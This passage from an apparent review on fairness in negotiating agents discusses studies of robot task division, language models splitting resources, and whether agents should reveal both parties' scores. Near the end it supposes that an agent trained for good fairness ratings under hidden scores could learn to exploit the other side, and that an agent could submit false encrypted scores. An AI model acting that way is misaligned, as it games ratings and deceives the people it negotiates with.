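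In a later study, people did rate fairness, but they gave the division designed to be fair a much lower score than its designers predicted. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot in a virtual bakery assign cookie-decorating tasks to each participant and a teammate, a program that the participant believed was another person. One version of the robot maximised the number of cookies. The other balanced the tasks so that each teammate's skills and preferences counted equally. The balanced division scored 7 on a seven-point scale under the researchers' formula, but the six participants gave it 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for the version that maximised cookies.

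Balancing gave the more skilled person fewer chances to do what they did best, and participants seemed to resent this. They also considered how difficult the tasks were, which the formula left out. Chang and colleagues then tried a rule that gave most of the weight to the team's output but also compared how much each person got to do preferred tasks with how much skill that person brought. Seven new participants rated this rule 5.00, against 4.86 for the version that only maximised cookies.

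The score for the version that maximised cookies rose from 2.67 to 4.86, although its rule was the same. The researchers told participants in the second study what each robot took into account, and that explanation may have mattered more than the new rule. But the second group also had different teammates, and with six participants in the first study and seven in the second, even large differences could be due to chance. The robot also assigned tasks without negotiating, so nobody could refuse its division.

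### When language models split things equally

A language model can propose an equal split without a formula, but it may do so because an equal split is convenient. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share resources such as wood and stone. Each model had private projects that needed different mixtures of these resources. The two could talk before each chose what to take, and if together they took more of any resource than was available, both got nothing.

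Both models took the same amount of a resource in 12.5 percent of 2,880 rounds, and 48.8 percent of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness", a safe division that lets the models avoid finding out what each side needs. But their success rates for each pair of models imply that about 48 percent of all rounds fell short, including those in which the models took too much. Equal splits may therefore have been no worse than the models' other choices.

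When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models both sides' projects from the start, equal splits with poor results fell from 5.0 percent of rounds to 1.7 percent. But the pair did not reach the best joint result more often (50.0 percent of rounds, down from 52.9 percent). Instead, the models more often settled on an early plan and kept repeating it. The study used smaller or older models than the best now available, and no people rated the divisions.

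### Choosing what to equalise

Evidence from people suggests that an agent should start with what both sides can see. Roth and Malouf's players moved towards equal money only when they could compare their payoffs, and many Spliddit users distrusted uneven divisions based on preferences they couldn't see. An agent that equalises hidden scores may therefore produce a deal that is fair by its own calculation but looks lopsided to everyone else.

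The reason for a difference in scores also matters. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents mostly compensated for need but not for taste, so an agent that treats every low score as grounds for compensation would go against their judgement. The agent usually can't verify a need, but it could ask about the reason and leave the decision to its user.

#### When to offer equal shares

Equal shares are a good first offer when the agent knows little about the other side. With additive scores, a wrong guess about Ben's tastes can't leave him with less than half of the total value. But equal shares give up the gain from a better trade.

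The agent can recover some of that gain by treating the equal split as a starting point. It could offer Ben two of Ana's lamps for one of his books. He can judge this offer by his own scores, and if he accepts, he presumably prefers the new deal to half of everything. Yang and Nyarko's trial gives some support for proposing such improvements. But their pairs started from deals they had negotiated themselves, so nobody has shown that people would react the same way to an agent that starts from an equal split.

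#### A floor for the other side

An agent that starts from an equal split and offers trades never leaves the other side with less than the split was worth to them. Other agents need an explicit minimum for the other side's score. Half of that side's best possible score is a natural choice, and Ben can check it without knowing anything about Ana. This minimum rules out giving Ana all the books, because Ben would then score only 40 out of 100. Most agreements in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment met this standard.

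Lower floors may be acceptable when people differ in ability. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Claure and others in which a program decided how often each member of a team played a game. Weaker players thought it unfair when they got at most 25 percent of the turns, but stronger players did not. At 33 percent, both groups thought it fair. A floor can also be too low for someone with a good alternative, so the agent should never offer a person less than they would get without a deal. A floor of one half would prevent the agent from giving more to the person in greater need, which most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents supported.

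#### How large a gap to allow

Programmers often choose the allowed gap between the two sides' scores by hand. Kwon and colleagues' agent counts an opponent's offer as fair if the scores differ by no more than 4 points, or if the opponent asks for no more than half of the maximum. The second condition protects only the agent, because an offer that gives the opponent almost nothing also passes.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula suggests a less arbitrary limit. Suppose a deal gives Ben g points more than an equal split but leaves him k points behind Ana. He prefers the deal to the equal split if g is greater than α times k, where α is how much he minds being behind. With Fehr and Schmidt's weights, 90 percent of people have an α of 1 or less, so they would prefer any deal in which the gap is smaller than their own gain. The other 10 percent have an α of 4, so they would prefer the deal only if the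 gap were less than a quarter of their gain. But these weights come from games played for cash, and people may care less about a gap in points.

### Explaining an offer

An explanation may help most when a deal is slightly unequal. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports an exploratory test in which language models proposed divisions to each other. When the models were supposed to collaborate, they mostly accepted equal splits, however the proposer presented them. They accepted 6 to 4 splits mainly when the proposal was both polite and well explained, and almost always refused 7 to 3 splits. People might react differently, but the bakery study also suggests that an explanation may help.

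A useful explanation for Ben would mention things he can check, such as what he would have got from an equal split and which trades improved on it. Jonker and colleagues suggest that the agent should also say whether it rates an offer as fair by the chosen principle, so the user can disagree and explain why. They add that early offers need not be fair, since negotiators often start far apart. They also say that users can tell better than current software when the talks are nearly over.

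An agent can't safely explain everything to the other side. Vente and colleagues point out that an opponent can easily exploit an agent it can predict, so the agent's own user should understand its plans better than the opponent does.

### Should the agent show both scores?

A designer could argue for hiding the scores. A visible gap may provoke anger, as the frustration of the students in Istanbul suggests, and people who can't see the other side's payoff tend to assume it is about equal to their own. If both sides are content, telling them about a gap might spoil a good deal. The scores are also often estimates, so the agent could start a quarrel over a gap that doesn't exist.

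But if people are content only because they don't know how well the other side did, their contentment is a poor sign that the deal was fair. Buyers in Huang and colleagues' experiment took advantage of sellers who could not see the gap, and an agent trained to get good fairness ratings with hidden scores could learn to do the same. The risk that showing scores will anger people is also uncertain, because the evidence from Istanbul is thin. An agent could try to reduce that risk by showing the range of possible deals along with the scores.

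Keeping a score private is different from misleading someone about it. Negotiators commonly keep their limits to themselves, and Ana's agent would serve her badly if it told Ben what hers were. It can withhold her scores without telling him that the two of them did equally well. If it has only guessed his scores, it can say so.

When both sides are willing to share their scores, a method Blagoev describes keeps either from seeing the other's scores and then adjusting its own. Each agent sends its scores in encrypted form, and they exchange the keys only after both have sent them. An agent can still lie by encrypting false scores from the start. People have less reason to lie to a neutral program that interviews both sides in confidence, like the one in Yang and Nyarko's trial, though they would have to trust it to keep their answers private.

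Designers can ask people to rate the fairness of the same deal before and after they see both scores. If the ratings fall sharply, the agent seemed fair largely because people could not see the scores.
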